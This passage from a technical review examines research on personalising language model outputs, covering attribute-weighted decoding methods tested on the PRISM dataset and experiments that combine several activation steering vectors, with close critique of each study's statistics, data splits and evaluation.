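Karmakar and colleagues also measured the effect of differences in score scale, which can distort Drift's weights too. A reward's influence on the choice between candidates depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary. In their system, harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as honesty scores, so with equal weights honesty would have had 9% of the influence. When they rescaled the scores to vary equally, the combined rating rose from 0.52 to 0.74. MOD does not rescale scores,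 so equal weights may not give equal influence there either.

The paper's own method came first with 0.80, but it barely responded to the weights. Its honesty rating was lower with all the weight on honesty than with some mixed weightings, and the overall correlation between the requested weights and the resulting scores was only 0.21. Its answers were better on average, but a user who changed the weights might not notice a difference.

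### Checking simulated users against real ones

Kirk and colleagues tested directly how well a simulated user can stand in for a particular person. Their 530 returning participants each talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, based on the person's demographics and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

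The simulations reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, though a high correlation can easily arise by chance with only four models. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants weren't perfectly consistent either, but they ranked their highest-rated model first 69% of the time.

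Simulated users may therefore be good enough to find out which model most people like, but miss many of the individual differences that a user weight vector is meant to capture. The simulated participants were also far more alike than the real ones in what they talked about, and the order in which the models appeared influenced them more. Perspective avoids part of this problem because its personas don't represent particular people, so GPT-4 can't misjudge what a real person wanted. But this also means that results on Perspective don't show how well Drift would work for a real person.

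## Tests on real people's choices

The simplest way to test a weight vector on a real person is to fit it to some of their recorded choices and count how many of the rest it predicts correctly. This doesn't require a language model to estimate what the person would like. But few people have enough recorded choices for this test.

### PRISM

Most of these tests use PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible"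 to "Perfect". The top-rated model continued the conversation and gave two answers to rate at every later turn. The dataset has 27,172 turns, about 18 per person, which fits Kim and colleagues' count of 19.5 preference pairs.

This design limits what we can learn about attribute weights from the choices. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. Ana, who mainly wants short answers, would have had little chance to show that preference. Most of the conversations were about values or controversies, so participants may often have picked an answer for its opinion rather than its style.

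After the opening turn, both answers also come from the same model and are more alike in style, content and rating, so many pairs are probably near ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the preferred answer's reward is only 0.5 higher, even the person's true weights will predict the choice 62% of the time. An accuracy of 65% on PRISM may therefore be closer to the best possible than it looks.

Before talking to any model, survey participants rated how important it was for answers to be factual, creative, well written and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models or the task design could be responsible. The weak correlation fits Kim and colleagues' view that people struggle to state their preferences, but it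 would also appear if people knew their general preferences well and applied them differently in each conversation.

### Drift's test on six people

Kim and colleagues selected six PRISM participants with more than 50 pairs each, although an appendix to the paper gives the maximum as 50. They fitted Drift's weights to between 10 and 40 of each person's pairs, then predicted that person's held-out choices. Reward models trained on the same pairs did little better than guessing, and Drift was clearly more accurate than them at 40 pairs. The attributes with the largest weights varied a lot from person to person.

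In the most prominent result, Drift used 50 examples from one participant, user1008, and predicted 70% of her held-out choices. Kim and colleagues don't report how many choices were held out, but someone with 70 pairs would have only 20 left for testing. The standard error would then be about 10 points, putting 70% just two standard errors above chance. All six people were also unusually talkative. With more than 50 pairs from about six conversations, many pairs share a conversation, so some test choices may closely resemble those used for fitting.

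This 70% is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's roughly 57% from participants' self-descriptions, but the difference doesn't establish that a few dozen choices reveal more about a person than their own account does. Kim and colleagues don't report a separate GPT-4 Turbo figure for user1008, so the two figures may describe different people. The descriptions also contain a lot that has little to do with answers, such as what matters most in someone's life. A fair comparison would use the same people and the same test pairs for both methods.

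Kim and colleagues had no reliable way to score new text for these people, so they printed examples instead. One participant had asked whether there were UFO sightings "hidden from us" and preferred the answer that was more open to the possibility. Kim and colleagues describe the answer steered by Drift as more open than the unsteered one. But both answers start with a statement that there is no conclusive evidence of extraterrestrial life, then list reasons why sightings might be hidden. The clearest difference is a statement in the unsteered answer that it is neutral and balanced. A reader might struggle to tell which answer Drift had adapted to the participant.

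### Do one person's tastes change with the prompt?

Drift gives each person the same weight vector for every prompt. Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because people construct preferences in context rather than having a fixed set, a view they take from the psychologist Paul Slovic. They are concerned with tastes that change with the question, unlike Chloe's taste for jokes, which changes with the length of an answer.

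The paper includes examples from PRISM and from a dataset in which people compared model-written summaries of Reddit posts, though its tables appear to swap the names of the two datasets. One person preferred a neutral summary of a post about wedding invitations, but a fuller story for a post about an insurance claim. Another person asked for a poem about a white cat and preferred the reply with a question about what kind of poem to write. The same person preferred information to a question when the topic was whether people should eat meat.

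These examples are weak evidence because each reversal rests on only two choices. Suppose someone always leans towards brevity but picks the shorter answer 70% of the time. Two of their choices will then conflict 42% of the time, so a search through a large dataset would find many apparent reversals even if nobody's tastes changed. The answers can also differ in more important ways than style. In another example, a user who wants to cook lasagne prefers a step-by-step recipe to an answer that says only that there are many great recipes. That choice is weak evidence that they like numbered steps. To show a real change, we would need several consistent choices on each topic.

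### How EXACT works

Yu and colleagues' method, EXACT, stores a separate set of attributes for each past prompt. It starts with a preference pair and a library of 42 attributes, which is nearly the same as Drift's and includes the neutral prompt. The one-at-a-time search described earlier then picks three attributes that together make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Yu and colleagues found that using more than about five attributes brought little benefit.

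This greedy search needs 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 tests, whereas trying every possible set of three would take 11,480. Yu and colleagues prove that the search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score if adding attributes never lowers the score. Here γ measures how large the attributes' separate gains are compared with their joint gain. The guarantee is 63% when γ is 1, its maximum, and falls when attributes help mainly in combination, because γ is then smaller.

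In practice, the search did much better than that. When Yu and colleagues tried every set of three on the summary data, the greedy choice reached 90% to 97% of the best score, depending on the model. This suggests that few attributes are useful only when combined with a particular other attribute. It doesn't show that their effects are additive, because greedy search also works well when attributes overlap, as "direct" and "concise" do.

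When the user sends a new prompt, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the past prompt with the most similar embedding. It then adds the past prompt's attributes to the new prompt in a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The model answers with no change to its logits. Retrieval takes about 5% of the total running time.

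EXACT is therefore a way of writing prompts automatically, and it doesn't use weights. An attribute is either in the prompt or not, so Ben can't ask for a little humour and a lot of technical detail. He also can't ask for less of an attribute unless the library contains its opposite.

Whether retrieval helps depends on how much a person's tastes change from topic to topic. Suppose Ben has made 16 choices between a technical and a plain answer, four on each of four topics, and he follows his taste 75% of the time. The table shows how often each method correctly identifies which kind of answer he prefers on the topic of his next question, with ties broken at random.

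| Method | Same taste on all four topics | Opposite taste on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 16 choices | 98% | 68% |
| One choice on the same topic | 75% | 75% |
| Majority of the four choices on the same topic | 84% | 84% |

Pooling all of Ben's choices is much better if his taste is constant, but a single choice on the right topic is better if his taste reverses on even one topic in four. Averaging his choices within the topic beats using a single choice in both cases. EXACT loses this advantage because it retrieves only one past prompt. If that prompt appears in several pairs, EXACT keeps only the attribute set with the highest score.

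Yu and colleagues support retrieval with a theorem. It shows that the average of all a user's prompts can be far from the centre of any one topic, and that with enough examples the software can identify the right topic. But the theorem is about the positions of prompts in the embedding space, and it assumes that a user's tastes follow the same topics.

### The rerun of Drift

Yu and colleagues compared EXACT with Drift, a prompt that contains the user's past choices, and a reward model trained separately for each user. They ran the experiment three times on each dataset, with ten newly sampled people each time. They used 80% of each person's pairs for fitting and 20% for testing. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly.

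| Data | Method | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | History in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| PRISM | Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| PRISM | Reward model | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 |
| PRISM | EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Summaries | History in the prompt | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Summaries | Drift | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| Summaries | Reward model | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
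| Summaries | EXACT | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

Drift does much worse here than one would expect from its 70% for user1008. On PRISM it beats the history prompt by only one or two points, and on summaries with Gemma it scores five points lower than the history prompt.

Yu and colleagues' test probably put Drift at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues chose people with many pairs and fitted each person's weights on up to 40 or 50 pairs. Yu and colleagues sampled PRISM participants at random, so a typical person had about 16 pairs for fitting, which is very few for estimating 41 weights. Drift also scored the answers with a small model, while EXACT used the large one. Yu and colleagues' lower figures are still more relevant, because their sample is more typical of PRISM.

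The test sets were also small. PRISM had ten people with about 20 pairs each, which left around 40 test pairs per run, or 120 over the three runs. The standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 8 points for one run and 4.5 points for all three. Drift's lead over the history prompt is well within that margin. EXACT's lead over Drift is larger, at 5 to 10 points on PRISM, and EXACT also leads Drift with every model on the summaries.

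Yu and colleagues report between-run standard deviations of about 1 point or less, often below 0.3. Runs on different people with so few test pairs should vary far more, so these figures are too small to be a believable margin of error.

The methods may not have been scored the same way either. In a separate experiment on the summaries, Yu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the attributes shift the probabilities towards the preferred answer, compared with the plain prompt. EXACT's figures for Llama and Gemma are the same there as in the main comparison. If the main comparison used the same rule, EXACT's score removes differences that existed before personalisation, such as the low probability of a long text. The history prompt may not have had this advantage. The comparison with Drift is probably fairer, because Drift's score also measures a change from a neutral prompt.

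That separate experiment gives the most direct evidence that tastes change. Yu and colleagues replaced retrieval with a single attribute set for all of a user's prompts, and accuracy fell from 65.1% to 57.4% with Llama, 66.0% to 57.2% with Gemma and 60.8% to 54.2% with Qwen. However, the single set was a weak baseline. It seems to have been the highest-scoring of the sets found for individual pairs, so one unusual choice could determine it. Using the set that best explained all of the user's choices together would have better tested whether one description is enough.

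### Repeated prompts in the training and test data

A more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues shuffled each person's pairs at random when dividing the data, without keeping pairs that share a prompt together. They note that PRISM may contain repeated prompts.

Suppose a participant rated four answers to an opening message, and the dataset pairs the favourite with each of the other three. If one of these pairs is in the test set, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. EXACT will then retrieve the identical prompt, along with attributes chosen because they made the favourite more probable. It can therefore predict the test choice correctly without any information about how the person's tastes vary between topics. Drift would also fit its weights to the training pairs from this prompt, but they would have less influence because it fits the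 same weights to all the person's other choices.

The summary data contain many repeats too. After Yu and colleagues removed duplicates, one person's training pairs covered only eight different posts. The study selected people with at least 20 pairs, so this person must have had at least 16 for training, and at least half of those repeated a post. The person's ten test prompts retrieved only two of the eight posts. Retrieval was trivial if several of the prompts were copies of those two posts, but if all ten were different, at most two could have been exact matches. Yu and colleagues don't report the overlap, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the results.

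Overlap between the two sides of the split would raise EXACT's accuracy with retrieval much more than its accuracy with a single attribute set, which matches the reported pattern. This is easy to fix by keeping all pairs with the same prompt on the same side and, for PRISM, keeping whole conversations together. If retrieval kept most of its advantage after this change, that would be good evidence against describing a person with one weight vector.

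Yu and colleagues also point to the attribute sets. For one person, retrieval used two sets, "internet slang, concise, humor" and "formal, concise, exclamatory", which look like very different moods. But each set was selected from thousands of possible sets as the best explanation of a single choice, so the sets would often differ even for someone whose tastes never changed.

They also tested generated summaries, using Gemini 3 Flash to read a person's past choices and pick the summary that suited that person better. Against unsteered text, EXACT won 72% to 78% of comparisons and Drift won 66% to 69%, depending on the model. Drift won 66% with Gemma, the model on which it had predicted people's choices less well than the history prompt. So a method can predict choices poorly and still produce text that the judge picks. No person read these summaries, and PRISM-X showed that a language model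 can be poor at predicting an individual's favourite.

### People judging new answers

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) did ask people to judge new answers. Their method, PReF, learns base rewards from other users' choices, much as LoRe does. It estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression on the differences between paired answers, with a penalty on large weights. Kim and colleagues left this estimator out of their comparison. PReF also chooses which pairs to show, favouring those whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. On simulated users, choices on 15 pairs selected this way were as useful as choices on more than 40 random pairs.

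For the live study, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each person saw 30 prompts with two answers each and could pick either or neither. The software used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version revised to suit the participant. The participants didn't know about this division. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

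This is encouraging for weighted sums, especially because the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play 84 users who each liked two traits, such as formality and verbosity, and learned eight base rewards from the simulated users' choices. Rewards learned from such simple users seem like they can still be useful for real people.

Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't change GPT-4o's parameters, so instead of steering the model during generation, they had it revise each default answer in many styles and used the participant's weights to pick one revision. The result therefore supports the weights, but gives little evidence about whether steering toward several attributes at once produces good text.

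More importantly, nobody judged answers chosen with another participant's weights. The personalised answer was always a revision of the default, and some revisions may be better for nearly everyone, for instance because they are more engaging. If answers chosen for a different person had also won 60% of the time, most of the gain would not be due to personalisation. Pădurean and colleagues' larger study of UserAlign also lacks this comparison.

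Some people chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes didn't include anything that mattered to the second group. Those people's preferences might also interact or change with the prompt, which no fixed set of weights could capture. With 15 test choices per person, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart.

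Shenfeld and colleagues also report results on PRISM, but they had GPT-4o choose between answers on participants' behalf, using their profiles. They did this because their training method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which PRISM doesn't provide. With ten of these simulated choices, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time, compared with 62% for answers generated using system prompts that participants had written. No participant judged the answers, so these results belong with the evidence from simulated users.

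### Can people notice the steering?

A different kind of study asks whether people can see the effect of turning the steering up. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run a model with and without a sentence about the user, such as "I enjoy comedy movies", and amplify the difference:

h = h_context + λ (h_context − h_plain)

Here h_context and h_plain are the logits with and without the sentence. At λ = −1 the sentence has no effect, and at λ = 0 it acts as an ordinary prompt. At λ = 1 the formula has the same form as Dekoninck and colleagues' 2M_formal − M. The formula resembles Drift with a single attribute, except that a free-form description of the user replaces the attribute prompt.

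He and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 70 film descriptions, which covered 14 combinations of a film and a favourite genre, each at five values of λ from −1 to 3. The participants rated how personalised each text was from 1 to 5, without knowing λ. Their ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67). GPT-3.5 gave most of the texts a 3 or 4 and didn't reliably rate those with a higher λ as more personalised, so using it in place of the participants would have missed the effect.

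The result shows that λ gives people visible control over the strength of personalisation, including well beyond what an ordinary prompt achieves, but it doesn't show that they want stronger personalisation. Everyone rated the same texts for an imaginary film fan and was told to ignore factual accuracy. At λ = 3, the text for a comedy fan mentions "Replicant humor" in *Blade Runner 2049* and describes one actor's campy delivery as comic relief. That is personalised, but a real comedy fan might have preferred the text at λ = 0, which suggests that the film may not make them laugh out loud.

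The study also varied only one preference at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effects of several would add up. He and colleagues regard combining different pieces of context as the main limitation of their method.

*SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later tested Context Steering on real people's writing. The researchers took the 100 most active users from a set of Amazon film reviews and another 100 from Reddit, gave Qwen models some of each person's past writing, and measured how closely the generated text resembled what the person wrote. In three of the four combinations of task and model, Context Steering matched the person's own text more closely on average than putting the past writing in the prompt did. In the fourth, Reddit posts with the larger model, Context Steering improved on unpersonalised text by an average of 9% across four measures, while putting the past writing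 in the prompt improved on it by 16%.

Zhao and colleagues think part of the problem is that much of what people write has nothing to do with their tastes. Their method picks out words in a person's past texts that become more probable when the model is given that person's other texts. A language model turns these words into a short description of the person's style, and the software steers with that description instead of the raw history. In the case where Context Steering had done worst, this raised the average improvement from 9% to 35%.

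These scores measure how well a model imitates someone's writing, which is different from giving them answers they like. A person who writes long, chatty film reviews may still want a short, plain answer about why bread rises.

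## Experiments that add several attribute vectors inside the model

Activation steering adds attribute vectors partway through the network, whereas Drift and MOD add attributes together in the logits. With activation steering, the effects of several vectors therefore have to persist through the later layers.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Many recent experiments follow a procedure from *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), which Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restate in *PERSONA*. A developer describes an attribute in a sentence or two. A strong language model then writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt to encourage the attribute and one to suppress it. It also writes forty questions likely to bring out the attribute and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100. The model to be steered answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt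 while the software records its activations. The other half are for testing.

The steering vector for a layer is a difference between two averages, taken over the tokens of the answers:

v = (mean activation with the attribute) − (mean activation without it)

Subtracting cancels what the two groups of answers share, such as their topics. If the activations were lists of just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in humorous answers and (1, 2) in serious ones, the vector for humour would be (2, −1).

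To steer, the software adds a multiple of each vector to the activations h at a chosen layer, at every token:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

For a user with weight vector p, each coefficient α_i would be the overall strength α times the weight p_i. With α = 2, Ben's weight of 0.3 for humour would add 0.6 × (2, −1) = (1.2, −0.6). A negative coefficient suppresses the attribute.

Developers find the layer at which to add a vector by trial and error. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same coefficient at each. The vector for "careless" produced a trait score of 84 at layer 20 and less than 18 at each of the other four.

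### What the later layers do to the sum

The method closely resembles Drift. Both compare a model's behaviour under two prompts, multiply the difference by a weight and add up the results. But Drift takes the difference between logits, which then go through only a softmax, whereas a vector added at layer 20 of a 28-layer model still passes through eight more layers.

If the pushes are small, this hardly matters, since halving two small pushes cuts their interaction to about a quarter.

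Larger pushes can cause responses that neither vector causes alone. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the sizes of the pushes towards two attributes. A push of 1 towards either attribute alone leaves the output at 0, but a push of 1 towards both raises it to 0.5. This can happen even if the vectors are perpendicular, so neither contains any part of the other.

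Llama and Qwen models also rescale the activations to a standard size before each layer reads them, which weakens each vector's effect when several are added. Suppose h and each steering vector have length 10, and all of them are perpendicular to one another. Adding one vector brings the total length to 14.1, so that attribute's share is 10/14.1, or 0.71. With two vectors, each attribute's share falls to 0.58, and with four to 0.45.

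Another difficulty is that the software extracts each vector when nothing else is steering the model. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes the poor results of plain addition to this kind of interference, where the shift from one vector changes the conditions for the next.

### An early failure with one summed vector

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours at once: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia, sycophancy and wealth seeking. They used questions with two possible answers. A myopia question, for example, offers a choice between an 8% chance of $100 now and a 12% chance of $200 a month later. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the behaviour.

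They merged the five vectors into one by taking their sum or mean, with or without each vector's best individual coefficient, and then added or subtracted the result. Only myopia showed a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even there one version of the subtraction made the model more myopic. The merged vectors barely changed wealth seeking, although its own vector had worked well. The effect on immigration was usually the opposite of what was intended. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

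Adding the vectors at separate layers worked better than merging them, although van der Weij and colleagues had expected problems because each vector changes the activations to which the next one is added. When they added one vector at each of layers 11 to 15, myopia and wealth seeking moved about as much as they had with a single vector. Agreeableness and immigration responded weakly and less reliably. Sycophancy didn't respond, but it had barely responded to its own vector either.

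Averaging five vectors gives each one only a fifth of its strength, so some of the weak results are unsurprising. This can't explain the weak results from summing, which keeps each vector at full strength. The model only had to choose between two answers, so the experiment can't show how combining vectors would affect a paragraph of text.

*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) suggests that giving each vector its own layer doesn't always help. It steered two models towards groups of three or four undesirable traits, using vectors from two extraction methods. Separate layers produced stronger control than one averaged vector in 11 of 14 comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 6 of 14 on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. On a sample prompt, the layer most receptive to a trait also changed as the model wrote, so a layer that suits the start of an answer may not suit the rest.

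### Thirty-six writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) comes closest to testing personalisation. It uses 36 preferences from PLUME, a benchmark in which simulated users want summaries and emails written in particular styles. One user, for instance, wants film reviews summarised using stream of consciousness, onomatopoeia, imagery and the style of old-time radio. PLUME's designers chose each set of preferences to go together, so conflicting preferences don't explain a method's failures.

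Subbiah and colleagues used the Persona Vectors procedure to extract a vector for every preference from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried each vector at layers 16 and 20 with a range of coefficients, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with coherence of at least 75, and stopped searching early if a trait score reached 90.

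Many vectors worked badly even when added alone. When steering failed, Qwen more often produced incoherent text, while Llama more often produced sensible text that didn't show the trait. Six preferences were among the ten easiest to steer in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten hardest in both: rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional expressions and third-person narration. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

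Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text in a familiar way. This fits rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the software adds the same vector at every token. It fits less well for capitals used for emphasis, which affect only a few words but were easy to steer, and for a screenplay's format, which shapes the whole text but was hard to steer.

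The vectors also worked differently on new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues extracted and tuned them on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. When they used the vectors to write PLUME's summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. In both models, second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the PLUME tasks used a different judge (GPT-4o) and a different scale. But if the effect of a coefficient depends this much on the task, a weight that gives Ben the right amount of humour in a quick answer could give him too much or too little in an email.

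### Two vectors, then four

Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining vectors:

- *Orthogonalised*: remove from the second vector the part that points along the first, then add the two with their own coefficients.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own best layer, or at neighbouring layers if they share the same one.
- *Tuned mean*: multiply each vector by its own coefficient and take the average.
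- *Unit norm*: shrink every vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by one shared strength.

They first tested pairs of vectors on the same short questions they had used for tuning. The table shows the average trait score, the change from steering with one vector, and the coherence score.

| Method | Qwen: trait | Change | Coherence | Llama: trait | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
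| Orthogonalised | 47 | −29 | 37 | 57 | −16 | 56 |
| Different layers | 50 | −27 | 41 | 53 | −19 | 48 |
| Tuned mean | 45 | −30 | 48 | 52 | −20 | 65 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 37 | −40 | 97 | 46 | −26 | 95 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56 | −20 | 76 | 49 | −23 | 88 |

Every method lost at least 16 points of trait expression. The trait scores have standard errors of about 3 to 5 points, so the ranking on traits is uncertain, but the differences in coherence are far too large to be due to chance. The first three methods also overlap, because the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods are both identical to the different-layers method when the two vectors have different best layers.

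Some of these losses do not come from interactions between the vectors. The tuned mean halves each vector's strength when the vectors share a layer, so its trait scores should fall even if the vectors' effects add perfectly. Orthogonalising the vectors or placing them in different layers keeps them at or near full strength, and the main problem with these methods is incoherence. This is likely because tuning often chose a coefficient close to the largest that kept the text coherent, and the combination then added a second vector that was tuned the same way.

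With four vectors on the PLUME tasks, most methods had average trait scores of zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2, meaning that the text showed no overall sign of the user's preferences. The unit-norm methods still produced coherent text, and its coherence rose as the number of vectors grew.

That rise probably reflects weaker steering. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength at twice the length of an average vector, so with two vectors each gets a push of about one average length, and with four each gets half that. If the vectors are perpendicular, the combined push also shrinks, from 1.4 average lengths to 1. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as vectors are added, but this would mean tuning it again for each number of attributes.

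### Which pairs add up

Average scores can hide large differences between pairs. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20, each with a high coefficient of 2.5. They counted a trait as suppressed if its score fell more than 20 points below its best score with a single vector. Neither trait was suppressed in 64 pairs, only one was suppressed in 67, and both were suppressed in 40.

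All 40 of those double failures involved two traits that the model doesn't normally show. Pairs with at least one default trait, such as conscientiousness, never failed completely, but a default trait already scores highly without steering, so this is weak evidence that the vectors' effects combine. Among the 120 pairs with no default trait, only 35 kept both traits.

By contrast, Feng and colleagues found almost perfect addition for two vectors with a coefficient of 1 each:

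| Vectors added | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Sum predicts | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

The "nervous" vector also makes the text more careless, which a user might not want. But this side effect is also additive, so a developer could predict it and correct for it.

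Another of their experiments looks less additive when compared with their single-vector results. With only the "compassionate" vector in place, a coefficient of −1 cut that trait's score from 90.8 to 71.8. With an "outgoing" vector also in place, the same coefficient cut it only from 91.0 to 85.3. If the two experiments used the same scoring, as they appear to have done, the interaction is about 13 points. Positive coefficients on "compassionate" gave nearly the same scores with and without the "outgoing" vector, but those scores were close to 100, so they had little room to differ. Interactions may therefore be easier to miss in experiments that test only traits the model already shows.

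The sum may also be missing something before the later layers process it. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted joint vectors directly for pairs of personality functions by comparing characters who scored high on both with characters who scored low on both. They then found the weighted sum of the two single-function vectors closest to each joint vector. With the joint vector's length set to 1, the part left over had an average length of 0.38 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.35 on a Qwen model of the same size. For unrelated pairs of functions it was 0.77.

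So the sum captures most of the joint vector but not all of it. Some of the remainder could be noise, since each vector came from just ten characters at either extreme. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the fitted sum steers the model worse than the joint vector.

### Language and conciseness

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) make the best case for adding vectors at separate layers. They argue that earlier failures may come from choosing the wrong layers and strengths. In one test, they steered a model to answer English questions briefly and in another language, such as German or Korean. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion.

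The language vectors come from the difference between a model's activations on English sentences and on sentences in the target language. The conciseness vector comes from the difference between activations on prompts with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise". Language steering worked best early in the network and conciseness steering nearer the middle, so Kang and colleagues added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 of the smaller Llama, and at layers 16 and 36 of the larger one. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, overlapping slightly in the late layers.

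Kang and colleagues conclude that vectors can control two attributes at once if each vector is added at the layer where it works best. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of three measures: how often the answer is in the right language, how much shorter it is than normal, and how relevant and coherent it is. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a high score requires both attributes and a usable answer. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7.

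Many combinations of language and conciseness vectors scored well, particularly on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. But the results varied widely between languages, and on average they were generally worse than asking for a brief answer in the target language. One of the published successes is a German answer to a question about how vaccines work and what herd immunity is. It says that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain. It doesn't mention herd immunity, and it has several grammatical errors. Both vectors have clearly taken effect, but few users would be happy with the answer.

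### What could reconcile the results

The results conflict less than the conclusions because the two papers measure different things. Subbiah and colleagues measure how much of each trait survives compared with using one vector, while Kang and colleagues check whether both attributes appear together in a relevant answer. A pair of vectors can pass Kang and colleagues' test and still lose 20 points on Subbiah and colleagues' measure.

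The choice of attributes probably explains much of the remaining difference. A model can change an answer's language and length almost independently, and software can measure both by identifying the language and counting tokens. Two writing styles, by contrast, both affect the wording of the same sentences. The style of an old-time radio announcer and stream of consciousness call for different words, even if a skilled writer could combine them.

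Using separate layers can't be the whole explanation, because Subbiah and colleagues did so and got coherence scores of only 41 and 48. Their layers were at most four apart, though, while Kang and colleagues' were eight to twenty apart. Greater distance might help, but van der Weij and colleagues steered two behaviours well using adjacent layers.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular, but the other experiments suggest that this isn't enough. Subbiah and colleagues got some of their least coherent text from orthogonalising, which makes two vectors at the same layer exactly perpendicular. Zeng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.24 for pairs in which both traits were suppressed, 0.13 where both survived, and −0.02 where one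 dominated. Overlap may contribute to the worst failures, but pairs in the group closest to perpendicular still often lost a trait.

Coefficient size seems a better explanation for much of the failure. Feng and colleagues used moderate coefficients and found near-perfect addition, while Zeng and colleagues used the largest coefficients they had tried and Subbiah and colleagues tuned theirs close to the limit of coherence. This fits the idea that addition works for small coefficients and fails for large ones. It isn't a complete explanation, since the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors seem to interact even at coefficients of 1 and −1.

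A direct test of whether large pushes cause the interactions would add the same pairs of vectors at every combination of several strengths, including zero. If they do, halving both coefficients should remove about three-quarters of the interactions. Another useful test would replace the second vector with a random one of the same length. If the first trait weakened just as much, the cause would be general disturbance rather than a conflict between the two attributes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks this control.

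Most of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only Kang and colleagues tested much larger ones, and their results for combining language and conciseness didn't clearly improve with size. These experiments therefore give little evidence on whether larger models keep attributes more separate.

Nearly all the scores for style and coherence also come from AI judges. Feng and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91, which supports its scores for personality traits in text steered with one vector. For tuning, Subbiah and colleagues used a trait judge that had been checked against people only on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so its reliability on rhyme or old-time radio is less certain.

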